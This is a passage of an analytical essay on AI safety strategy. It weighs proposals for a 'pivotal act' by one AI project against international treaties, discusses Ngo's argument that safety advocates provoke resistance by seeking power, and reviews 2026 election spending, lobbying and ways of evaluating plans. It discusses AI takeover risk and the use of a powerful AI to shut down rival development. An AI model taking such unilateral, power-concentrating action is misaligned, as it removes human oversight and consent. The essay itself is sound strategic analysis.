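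Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the shutdown system, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had picked a stark example of his own to be frank about how frightening these things are. His reply is a good one, because ten governments can coerce an eleventh as thoroughly as one company could. But each of the ten can inspect the system and withdraw its part if the others misuse it, which gives the ten some protection and the eleventh less.

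The system might also fail without anyone attacking it. In the comments below the post, an engineer pointed out that if the method for recognising rogue AI makes mistakes, it will miss some real cases and raise false alarms, perhaps in a country that never agreed to take part. Another reader noted that the system would need constant updates to keep up with new AI, and that each update would give an attacker a way in. A single company would face these problems just as much as a group of states would.

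Another commenter, Rob B, thought that talk of processes would encourage complicated plans whose many layers hide the part that produces the result. Each added step can also fail. A plan with ten necessary steps, each 90% likely to work, succeeds only 35% of the time, which is a real problem for a treaty that needs ten ratifications. But some processes are made of alternatives instead of steps. If ten groups each try something different, each has a 10% chance, and any one success is enough, then at least one succeeds 65% of the time. Whether more participants make success less likely depends on whether all of them must succeed or only one.

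Rob B also distinguished two meanings of "safer". When American regulators restricted Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the potential harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may be more likely to follow.

### How persuadable are governments?

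The main objection, from a commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, was that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world in which they are worried and most organisations aren't. Telling them that the problem is the United Nations' responsibility doesn't help if they can't get the United Nations to care. The commenter thought these people were much more pessimistic than Critch about convincing global institutions, rather than committing a fallacy as he had claimed. Another reader suspected that most of them would admit a pivotal act probably wouldn't work, but thought regulation was even less likely to work.

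The objection also applies to the other side, because "the leading company should do X" isn't a plan for someone who doesn't run that company. The same commenter said that proposals for drastic action by companies one has little influence over might be both harmful to talk about and hard to act on.

The optimists have some historical support. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on combining DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. But that was one profession in one country pausing for less than a year, and AI companies have far more money at stake and rivals abroad. A reader of Critch's first post argued more modestly that shocks such as a pandemic or a startling new model can change politicians' priorities without making them wiser, and that people who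 have prepared can then get a lot done quickly.

The two sides also disagree about how suddenly AI will become dangerous. If progress is smooth, governments will see a series of warnings, and many small improvements can add up. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* complained that the idea of a pivotal act rules out such improvements, including a project with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Rob B expected a sudden jump, because an AI that can do physics well will probably be able to do biology and chemistry too. The commenter put the chance that pivotal acts are the solution at 2% to 5%, roughly the same odds Rob B gave for pivotal processes.

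Their estimates of the default risk matter just as much. Suppose that attempting a pivotal act would end in catastrophe 60% of the time. Someone who thinks catastrophe is otherwise 95% likely will think the attempt raises humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 40%. Someone who puts the default risk at 30% will think the same attempt cuts it from 70% to 40%. Rob B disliked comparing a pivotal act to a gambler rolling the dice again, and compared it instead to a specific key for a specific lock. But people still have to decide whether to attempt one, and their decision will depend on what they expect to happen otherwise.

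One reader asked why a safe AI couldn't protect people while other projects continued, by improving defences, deterring attacks or helping rivals reach agreements. Critch passed over this question when he accepted the argument's second step. This kind of protection works if defence is about as easy as attack. The reader later conceded that attack is often easier, and that careless projects might overtake the safe one because they spend less time on safety.

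### When any one of several actors can go ahead

Even if a pivotal act might be necessary, somebody has to judge when. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied decisions that any member of a group can take alone and that affect everyone. Suppose that an act would do harm, but each of N well-meaning actors has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

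1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This holds even if none of them is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic one decides for all of them, much as picking the top-rated plan from a list tends to select an overrated one (the optimizer's curse). In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner who thought a few could do little harm.

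Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act relies on the same arithmetic. Five AI projects are dangerous because only one has to misjudge its own safety. If that is a good reason to stop people from building AGI on their own judgement, it is also a reason to stop them from carrying out pivotal acts on their own judgement. Many groups have to decide early on whether to try to be the first with the necessary AI, and the most confident are the most likely to try. So the curse would still apply even if, as Yudkowsky could answer, only one group had that AI at first and N was then 1.

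The formula also assumes that the groups' errors are independent. Ten groups that have read the same essays may all make the same mistake, and the chance that at least one of them acts would then fall from 65% toward 10%. Consulting one another would also catch fewer errors, because the groups would share them.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this situation should lower their chance of acting alone until the group no longer acts too often. They can share what they know, though this may not end the disagreement. Each can also correct for the curse privately by asking what they would believe if they were the only one in favour. In one version of the model, an act's true value and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. If there is only one actor, they should go ahead when they estimate the act's value to be above 0. With two actors, each should require an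 estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. The actors can also vote and abide by the result, even if they privately disagree with it.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because a single mistaken actor can block a good act. Suppose each of the ten actors judges correctly 90% of the time, whether the act is good or bad.

| Who must agree | Chance that a bad act goes ahead | Chance that a good act fails |
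|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 65% | Almost zero |
| At least six | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All ten | Almost zero | 65% |

A majority vote does far better than either extreme, but only if voters are right more often than not. If each has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting a necessary action, perhaps because few governments understand the danger, a majority will block it 83% of the time. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's opinion of governments therefore has a reason not to defer to them. But such a person also needs a reason to think their own judgement is better, and confidence in it is not enough, because every overconfident actor has that too.

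Choosing the voters is also difficult. A vote limited to those able to carry out the act excludes the people the act would affect. It also excludes anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the act was a bad idea, which biases the result toward those who favor it. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this bias, because it would exclude people who refused to build such systems.

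Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their principle. Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission to defend people who act without society's consent. But a good average record for rebels is weak support for a pivotal act. Successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest. Past societies may also have been so hostile to independent action that they benefited from more of it. And a country can learn from a leak that turns out badly, while a failed pivotal act might leave nobody to learn from it.

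### What else could the winner do?

In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith asked what else an actor could do if it had enough power to carry out Yudkowsky's example. Carlsmith compared the idea with an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who feared that unrestrained competition would slowly destroy everything people value. Alexander saw that perfect coordination under one authority risks another Stalin, but still concluded that the only way out was a single "Gardener" over the universe. Carlsmith didn't say which risks of tyranny are worth taking to avoid which catastrophes, but thought people must not get the answer wrong.

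The essay is mainly about a way of thinking that makes the risk hard to see. It treats an agent as just a set of values plus some amount of power. On this view, seeking power is normal, a power-hungry AI is a problem only because it has the wrong values, and people with good values have no special reason to hold back. Carlsmith thinks this leaves out what societies have learned from living under people who sought total control, including checks and balances, individual rights and a suspicion of anyone who wants power in order to do good. Hoffman had a similar worry about altruists who feel responsible for everything. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith adds that pluralism and tolerance are among the values people want the future to keep, so a group could betray its own values by imposing them.

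Some defenders of pivotal acts agree that no small group should decide humanity's future. They want whoever acts to remove the immediate danger and then hand the larger decisions to a process that lets people change their minds. This is a much better aim than ruling, but it is hard to promise convincingly. If the group destroyed every AI chip, factories could make more, so it would need inspectors, informants and the ability to punish for as long as the danger lasted. It would then be something like a world government that the public could not remove.

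*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the same conflict in ordinary policy. Some dangers call for tighter control, such as letting only governments and trusted groups use the most capable models, but the danger that a few people will gain too much power calls for spreading AI widely and more openness. A measure that makes one kind of disaster less likely can make another more likely, so a planner who worries about only one will underestimate the harm the measure could do.

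### MIRI's turn to a treaty

MIRI no longer puts its main hopes in one careful project. In January 2024 it announced that technical research was very unlikely to make AI safe in time, and that it would focus on persuading governments and the public to halt development. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft international agreement. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI, track chips to check compliance, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

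This is only a partial reversal. Yudkowsky had already written in 2022 that holding back would work only if both hardware and software progress stopped everywhere, and the draft is meant to control both. It also partly answers the complaint that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, since it names the countries, the limits and the means of checking. The team admitted that the political will doesn't yet exist. The proposal is close to what Critch wanted, with states doing the stopping instead of an AI company, although a state that refused to join might see little difference between being stopped by other states and being stopped by a company.

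The change also shows that someone can be pessimistic about governments without favoring a pivotal act. They can think a treaty is unlikely and still prefer it, if they think a company is even less likely to build an AI that is both powerful enough to stop everyone else and safe enough to use.

### If there is little time

Short timelines, meaning forecasts that dangerous AI will arrive within a few years, seem to favour a single actor because treaties are slow. But one careful project would have to solve alignment by the same deadline. *AGI Ruin* says that people could probably solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, which gives little reason to think they can do it in a few years.

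| | Danger arrives in 3 years | Danger arrives in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree in time | 5% | 40% |
| One project can act safely in time | 1% | 20% |

The shorter deadline cuts the chance of an agreement to an eighth of what it was and the project's chance to a twentieth, which strengthens the case for working on the agreement. If the project's chance fell only to 10%, the shorter deadline would favour the project. A planner who knows that time is short also needs to know which plan the lack of time harms more before choosing between them.

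An agreement can also delay the danger. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats restraint as one of three things that make developing advanced AI safer, along with safety progress and better risk evaluation. Restraint gives researchers more time for the other two. Even a partial agreement would help if it delayed the danger from year 3 to year 5, whereas a group that got only halfway to a pivotal act would have frightened its rivals without protecting anyone.

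In 2022, Rob B wanted to slow the whole field down, but thought it would be close to suicidal to slow a careful project that was about to use its AGI, since less careful projects would be right behind it. These views are compatible only if people agree on the rules for that final stage beforehand, because there would be no time to negotiate them then. Rob B also thought disaster was much more likely if a project rushed into a pivotal act at the last minute than if people had debated it openly for years. Rob B's main complaint about Critch's posts was that they treated such acts as unmentionable, and the danger of a rushed act weakens the case for doing so.

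Belief in a short deadline can itself be dangerous because it gives people a reason to skip consultation and keep secrets, and a mistaken belief can last for years, as Szilard's fear of a German bomb did. Planners who doubt their own forecasts can still prefer steps useful on any timeline. For example, governments can start counting chips, training inspectors and deciding who may order a shutdown before anyone knows when these measures will be needed. If they wait until the danger is obvious, the only people able to act quickly may be those running the AI companies.

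## Does seeking influence provoke resistance that outweighs the gain?

Critch thought that merely planning a pivotal act would turn people against a company. Richard Ngo thinks that much milder bids for influence, such as raising money and advising governments, also provoke resistance. If planners regularly leave out this resistance, they rank power-seeking strategies too highly.

### Ngo's three claims

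Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, claimed that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking, meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever the motive. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to control how AI systems get their values. They prefer to hire and fund people who share their worries, recruit students as young as high school age, and try to keep some research and models secret. Ngo accepted that getting anything done requires some of this, but thought AI safety went further than most other advocacy groups.

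He suggested three causes. People in AI safety care more than most about consequences, and power is an obvious means to almost any consequence. They feel unusual urgency and responsibility, and many believe that the rest of the world won't act until it is too late. They also focus on elites with similar motives, partly because the movement is young and the risks are abstract.

Counterfactual reasoning is at most part of the first cause. A planner can care about consequences without working out a baseline, and someone who has never heard of counterfactual impact can still panic about a deadline or recruit only at famous universities. So even if Ngo is right about the community, changing how it calculates impact might not change its behaviour much.

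Ngo's second claim was that people resist those who seem to be gaining power, even those who mean well. Outsiders can't see motives, and people often invent good reasons for seeking power after deciding to seek it, so many judge a proposal by who would gain power. Ngo considered this a useful habit. By 2024, critics had attacked companies for withholding models and attacked billionaires for funding AI safety. Journalists had hinted at conspiracies, AI ethics researchers had asked whose values the systems would follow, and a movement had formed to speed up AI development and keep it open-source. Ngo added that advocates can easily overestimate the harm from bad publicity, and that avoiding it is often worse than putting up with it.

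His third claim was that the results of such strategies would vary more and more. Someone who takes AI seriously early can turn modest amounts of money and goodwill into a lot of power as AI becomes more important. But its importance will also attract people who are extremely good at winning power struggles, and safety advocates may lose to them.

Ngo recommended work more likely to seem legitimate, such as informing the public or finding ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated. He also advised caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because the risks will become clearer to everyone. He later added what he thought might be the most important lesson, that people who believe it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well will try to control others, since anyone outside their control could ruin the plan. When this provokes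 resistance, they become more worried and try to gain still more control.

### Is AI safety unusual?

Some readers objected to the word "community". Many academics who worry about AI have little to do with the research groups and funders of the San Francisco Bay Area, and even those groups fight with one another. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone runs the forum where Ngo posted, had tried to get the effective altruism community to shut down. Ngo compared such disputes to an Episcopalian explaining how different Baptists are, because outsiders hardly notice the differences that matter so much to insiders.

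Ngo's claim is about how outsiders react, so their view of safety groups is the one that matters. If outsiders treat all safety groups as one, a group that wins a seat on a government committee gets the whole benefit, while the suspicion falls on dozens of others. This also makes the downside easier to overlook.

Ordinary advocacy groups seek influence too. One reader asked whether Ngo was sure that the environmentalist Sierra Club or the British socialist Fabian Society sought less power than AI safety does. Ngo replied that he had claimed this only of "most" advocacy groups, and that movements differ in too many ways for pairwise comparisons to prove much. His reply is reasonable, but it leaves his comparison without evidence. Another reader asked for a rigorous comparison with the climate movement, but nobody in the discussion supplied one.

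It also matters who gets the power. One reader argued that asking the US government to stop anyone from building more dangerous AI hardly makes the person asking more powerful. Elsewhere in the discussion, Ngo wrote that most proposals for AI safety regulation are structurally power-seeking, because they would let safety advocates decide, openly or in effect, which models are allowed. Whether he is right depends on the proposal, since a law that courts enforce gives advocates less power than one that creates an agency staffed by their allies.

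Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post but didn't initially disclose this. Readers pointed out that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any safety group, and that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop it. Ngo added a disclosure and replied that people already expect companies to seek power. His job doesn't make his claims false, but if advocates hold back, the companies will hold much of the influence that the advocates give up.

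His advice about competence also has a limit, because laws need sponsors. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. An equally competent legislator with no interest in AI would probably have worked on something else. Sympathy matters more than competence when hardly anyone is paying attention, though the reverse may be true in a crisis, when everyone is.

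### Money in the 2026 elections

The industry began large-scale political spending before safety advocates did. In August 2025, technology investors and OpenAI's president launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. It had about $100 million and wanted light regulation, with national rules overriding state laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a rival network, Public First, started months later to counter it. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

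Leading the Future can't have been a response to Public First, although it may have been a response to earlier safety bills. The cryptocurrency industry had no comparable movement of altruists campaigning against it, yet it spent about $170 million on the 2026 elections, more than twice as much as the AI networks. An industry that fears regulation will apparently build a large political fund whether or not its opponents seem to be seeking power.

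The two AI networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. It was the safety advocates' most expensive race, and Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. By then, according to Fortune (2026), safety-minded groups had spent nearly $28 million on elections across the country and their opponents had spent $22 million. Nobody knows whether Bores would have done better or worse without the networks' spending.

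The industry also got poor results from its spending. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In the largest of these efforts, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, and on the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

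Counting the crypto and AI industries together, White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. Success rates over all races are much higher, but they mean little because they include easy wins. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

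These results fit Ngo's second claim, applied to the industry. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that industry money had made AI a more visible issue for voters. But people may also oppose a data centre because they expect higher electricity bills or fear for their jobs, not because of anyone's political power. Democrats also did well generally in the elections, winning control of Congress, so a Republican with industry backing may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

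### Attacks on safety groups

In September 2026, after several prominent figures in AI called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a presidential adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.

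Conservative outlets described safety groups as an organised interest with hidden backers. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported critics' charge that Moskovitz's network was running a coordinated campaign. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) questioned whether organisations that warn the public are independent. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) described a premeditated effort by a "sprawling network" of committees, charities and research groups.

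Ngo had recommended informing the public as a way to seem less power-hungry, but these articles treat public warnings as part of the scheme. One of his readers anticipated this in 2024, joking that Ngo would one day have to write another post about society's defences against people who focus on legitimacy, including conspiracy theories about anyone who tries to persuade the public.

### Resistance to power or to regulation?

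Ngo's claim is about resistance to particular people because they are perceived as seeking power, which would occur even if their proposals cost no one any money. Most of the events of 2025 and 2026 could be examples of either this or opposition to regulation itself, which would occur whoever proposed it.

The administration's stated reasons concern regulation. It argues that the safety worldview would leave the United States behind China. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, adds that the administration feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market. Trump also rejected an international slowdown when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of whom identifies as an effective altruist, warned of the danger. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores is also easy to explain as opposition to regulation, since he had written a law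 that the industry disliked.

Better evidence of suspicion about power comes from critics for whom regulation is not the issue. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) attacks the movement from the left, calling it an excuse for the oligarchy that Silicon Valley's elite wanted to build. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the researcher Naomi Saphra, who likened academics' distrust of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics had little to lose from AI laws, so their distrust probably had more to do with the closed and zealous community that Ngo described.

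The two kinds of resistance can also work together. A company that wants to avoid a law may accuse the law's supporters of secret coordination because voters dislike that more than they dislike the law. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several safety nonprofits. According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, the company's chief strategy officer said OpenAI was suspicious because so many groups had opposed its restructuring after Elon Musk sued it. OpenAI may really have suspected secret coordination, but it also had a strong interest in the restructuring.

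So far the accusations don't seem to have made the public less worried. Forlini reported that anti-AI feeling appeared to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The damage may be greater among officials, who could stop meeting safety groups or hiring their staff without saying why.

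### Would politics have divided people anyway?

A later reviewer of Ngo's post didn't dispute its facts but gave it a score of zero, because they thought Ngo had greatly underestimated how hard polarisation would be to avoid. Americans now sort themselves into parties that disagree about almost everything, so any issue that becomes prominent will tend to divide them unless the electoral system changes. Advocates need public attention to get laws passed, but that attention brings polarisation, however politely they behave.

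The reviewer's argument matters for counterfactual impact because resistance that would have come anyway belongs in the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign's supporters raise the chance of a safety law by 10 percentage points and its opponents lower it by 12. If the campaign provoked all the opposition, its net effect was to lower the law's chance by 2 points. If 9 of the 12 points would have been lost without the campaign, it caused only 3 points of the loss, and its net effect was to raise the law's chance by 7.

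In the discussion of his post, Ngo argued that advocates' criticism of open-source AI had helped turn a loose group of online enthusiasts for faster progress into an organised political force. He recalled flags daring the government to come and take people's chips, and said a proposed California safety law had pushed principled libertarians into the same camp. He predicted that this might lead to a White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. A reader replied that people who want the fastest possible progress would have fought any serious regulation. The White House did turn out much as Ngo predicted, but we would expect the same outcome if the reader were right.

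The parties have not divided neatly, however. NOTUS reported that attempts in Congress to limit state AI laws failed twice in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes Republicans who fought the limits, including then-Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who called them a violation of states' rights. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) brought safety groups together with trade unions, Christian organisations and Progressive Democrats of America. On the other side, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that a group with Sacks's blessing planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans alone.

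Polarisation was therefore stronger around the White House than among voters or in Congress. The reviewer may still be right about what will happen as AI becomes more prominent. But the breadth of these coalitions suggests that resistance depends not only on prominence but also on whether a senator hears about a bill from a union in her state or from a billionaire's foundation.

### Winning can do harm too

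In a talk published in March 2025, Ngo turned from the resistance safety advocates might meet to the harm they might do if they succeeded. He divided the movement's history into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out its main ideas. In the second, they founded organisations and looked for a few huge successes. In the third, they began to affect national politics and the world economy.

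Ngo thought the second wave's habits were dangerous in the third. If a start-up fails, its investors lose their money, so founders can reasonably take large risks. A movement that reshapes AI regulation can make things much worse for everyone, so it has to check that its effect will be good as well as large. A planner who ignored harmful outcomes would rank both kinds of project by the size of their effects.

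Ngo used environmentalism as a warning, arguing that the movement had worsened the problems it wanted to solve by opposing nuclear power and slowing construction with environmental reviews, though he credited it with channelling money into solar power. He admitted that he was being provocative and asked his audience to believe him about 80% as strongly as he spoke. He thought AI safety could go wrong in similar ways, by centralising control of AI in ways that made an AI takeover easier, or by burying useful safety techniques in bureaucracy.

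As a remedy, Ngo wanted much better thinking about society and politics, based on history and on the forces that will shape the next few decades. In his tentative model, those forces are technology, which is making exceptional talent more powerful, and bureaucracy, which is making it harder to get things done. He also wanted people whom others could trust to do the right things for the right reasons, because politics has few clear rules to stop people who behave badly. He did not want people in sensitive positions to be driven by guilt and heroic responsibility.

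If Ngo is right about the risk of large mistakes, some resistance is useful. Opponents who force advocates to explain a bill may find a fault in it before it becomes law, so a planner shouldn't count every delay as a loss.

### Asking openly

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that safety groups have been too timid to tell lawmakers and the public plainly about the risk of extinction, and have a habit of finding clever alternatives. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to such talk. Alfour thinks persuasion is easy because almost everyone cares about staying alive, and that the hard parts are getting lawmakers' attention, giving them the facts and finding something each of them can do. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and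 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation.

A critic replied that by their count only 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. That same February, 33 members had signed a motion about the dangers of AI chatbots, so the 35 signatures might reflect little more than a general dislike of AI. Alfour's contrast between honest and evasive strategies also leaves out what quieter methods achieved. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute. But gains that depend on a few sympathetic officials are easy to lose, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

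By May 2026 the number of supporters had risen to 125. lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it one of the fastest, though they belong to a group that works with ControlAI and acknowledge the conflict of interest. About three staff members had done most of the work, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Nearly half of the politicians who had a meeting and didn't already support the campaign signed afterward, but politicians who agree to meet are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse.

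The comparison looks less impressive if we count only members of the House of Commons.

| Campaign | Lawmakers gained per year, as reported | Members of the Commons gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 87 |

ControlAI's first figure includes members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI's pace in the Commons was about the same as Zero Hour's and less than half that of the People's Pledge. But both of those campaigns began with an issue politicians already knew well, while few politicians had heard of superintelligence.

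Winning lawmakers' signatures hasn't yet changed the UK government's policy. In September 2026, more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to back a bill to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government declined. Ministers may have objected to the ban itself, but they also hear much more from the AI industry than from ControlAI. lgonza's comparison lists at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry over 15 months, and about one with ControlAI.

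ControlAI seeks influence over government, so by Ngo's definition it is structurally power-seeking too. It differs in that anyone can read what it asks lawmakers to sign. This openness may reduce suspicion but doesn't remove it. A critic accused ControlAI of exaggerating the danger in an earlier campaign against deepfakes (convincing fake images and recordings of real people) and suspected that its real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading.

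### How to test the claim

A survey experiment could separate the two kinds of resistance. Researchers would describe the same bill, which requires a licence to train the most capable models, to everyone who took part. They would vary at random who proposes it and who grants the licences. The results might look like this:

| Support for the bill | Elected officials grant licences | Safety experts grant licences |
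|---|---|---|
| A trade union proposes it | 60% | 52% |
| A charity with a billionaire funder proposes it | 57% | 40% |

In these invented results, 40% of people don't support the bill even in its most popular form, and most of them probably object to regulation itself. Support falls by only 3 points when the charity proposes the bill and by 8 when experts grant the licences, but by 20 when both are true. Results like these would support Ngo's claim, while support near 60% in all four cases would count against it, at least as a claim about voters.

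Politicians, donors and companies may react differently from voters. The best evidence of how they react would be a monthly record of safety groups' large grants, senior appointments and bills, alongside hostile spending and press coverage. People are probably reacting to power if hostility rises after a grant or an appointment that involves no new rules, and to regulation if it rises only after bills. The same record for climate and animal welfare groups would show whether AI safety attracts more hostility than other movements of its size.

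ControlAI could run its own test by choosing at random which lawmakers first hear from its staff and which first hear from a worried constituent, then comparing how many in each group sign and how many later vote for a bill. If the constituents did much better, ControlAI could win more support by training constituents than by hiring more staff.

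## Which evaluation rules support cooperative and indirect safety work?

If ControlAI trained constituents to lobby Parliament, its bill might win more votes, but the campaign would depend less on ControlAI. Whether that counts as progress depends on the evaluation rule. We can see how much the rule matters by applying six rules to the same five plans: taking a senior post at a frontier AI company, founding a rival company, publishing an open safety standard, organising a coalition for a binding agreement, and training researchers or informing the public.

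A planner could estimate each plan's counterfactual impact, including everyone's foreseeable reactions, or calculate their own Shapley share of the result. They could identify their part in the best plan that a willing group could carry out. They could apply a generalisation test by asking whether the plan would still be good if everyone with similar confidence adopted it. They could reject any plan that gains power without consent or accountability. They could also combine these rules, using limits to exclude plans, counterfactual impact to choose among the rest, and shared credit to reward people afterwards.

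In the table, "if" or "unless" marks a judgement that depends on an assumption.

| Rule | Senior post | Rival company | Open standard | Coalition | Training or informing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | For, if the replacement would do worse | Against, if it speeds up the race much | For, if adoption is in doubt | For, if success is in doubt | For, if past results are a guide |
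| Shapley value | For, if the post carries a veto | Against, if AI does more harm than good | Weakly for | Weakly for | Weakly for |
| Best joint plan | For, if the group needs someone there | Against, unless the group wants it | For, if enough companies will adopt it | For, if enough parties will join | For |
| Generalisation test | Against, if it drains other work | Against, if it speeds up the race much | For, if people share one standard | For, if people share one coalition | For, until there are enough |
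| Limit on power | Allowed, if others can overrule the holder | Excluded, unless outsiders can stop it | Allowed, if small firms have a say | Allowed, if the people affected have a say | Allowed |
| Mixed rule | For, if useful and accountable | Excluded, unless outsiders can stop it | For, if adoption is in doubt | For, if success is in doubt | For, if past results are a guide |

### Counting everything, or sharing it out

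Counterfactual impact does not inherently favour any of the five plans. To apply this rule, a planner has to know how good the likely replacement is, how rivals will react, how close a standard is to wide adoption, and what earlier training programmes achieved. The rule fails when the planner's errors are all in the same direction, or when several people decide at once and misjudge each other.

The Shapley value requires even more knowledge, since it needs an estimate for every possible group, and it penalizes rival companies heavily. In the earlier example, Google working alone would create a 20% risk of catastrophe and a more careful laboratory a 10% risk. If each has an even chance of winning and competition adds 4 points, founding the careful laboratory cuts the overall risk from 20% to 19%. But the laboratory's Shapley share is 4.5 points of added risk, the average of the 10 points it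 would add by coming first and the 1 point it removes by coming second. The founder is therefore still blamed even though a less careful developer was already at work. But a founder who followed this score would not start the laboratory, and the 1-point reduction in risk would be lost.

A rule that divides credit among contributors gives cooperative work only weak support. Someone who writes an open standard has to share the credit with every company whose adoption is necessary, while someone who holds a veto through their job keeps a large share.

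### Choosing as a community

80,000 Hours, the careers charity that popularised replaceability, has also published the most detailed advice on looking for the best joint plan. *Doing good together*, which first appeared in 2018, warns against "single-player" thinking, in which people look for their own best act while treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed. That approach is reasonable when others won't respond, but it misleads people in a community whose members share goals and react to one another.

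80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach" instead. You list the best opportunities open to the whole community, work out the ideal way to spread people across them, and then do whatever moves the community closest to that ideal. This resembles Regan's procedure in a rougher, more practical form. In *Doing good together*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that people can coordinate this way without believing that a group is an agent in its own right.

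80,000 Hours began with a division of labor. In *How can we best work together as a community*, Todd recalls that he ran the charity while his friend Matt earned money and became one of its largest early donors. If both had gone to earn money, the charity would never have existed, and if both had worked for it, it would have struggled to raise funds and grown more slowly.

Assigning people by comparative advantage can send the best candidate for a powerful job somewhere else. Suppose Ann would achieve 10 units in a senior company post and 8 by writing a standard, while Ben would achieve 9 in the post and 3 on the standard. Together they achieve 13 units if Ann takes the post and Ben writes the standard, but 17 if they swap. Ann should write the standard because she would achieve 5 units more than Ben there, and only 1 more in the post.

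80,000 Hours also corrects a common mistake about replaceability. Suppose Amy takes a job worth 10 units that Bob would have taken with a probability of 80%. Single-player arithmetic gives her an impact of 10 − 8 = 2. But if taking the job frees Bob to do something else worth 7 units, her expected impact is:

2 + 80% × 7 = 7.6

A complete counterfactual estimate would already include the extra term, which raises Amy's impact only if Bob's next job is useful. If he would do 3 units of harm at a company that is speeding up the race, Amy's impact falls to −0.4. 80,000 Hours says that, to be conservative, it leaves out freed-up resources when it evaluates its own work.

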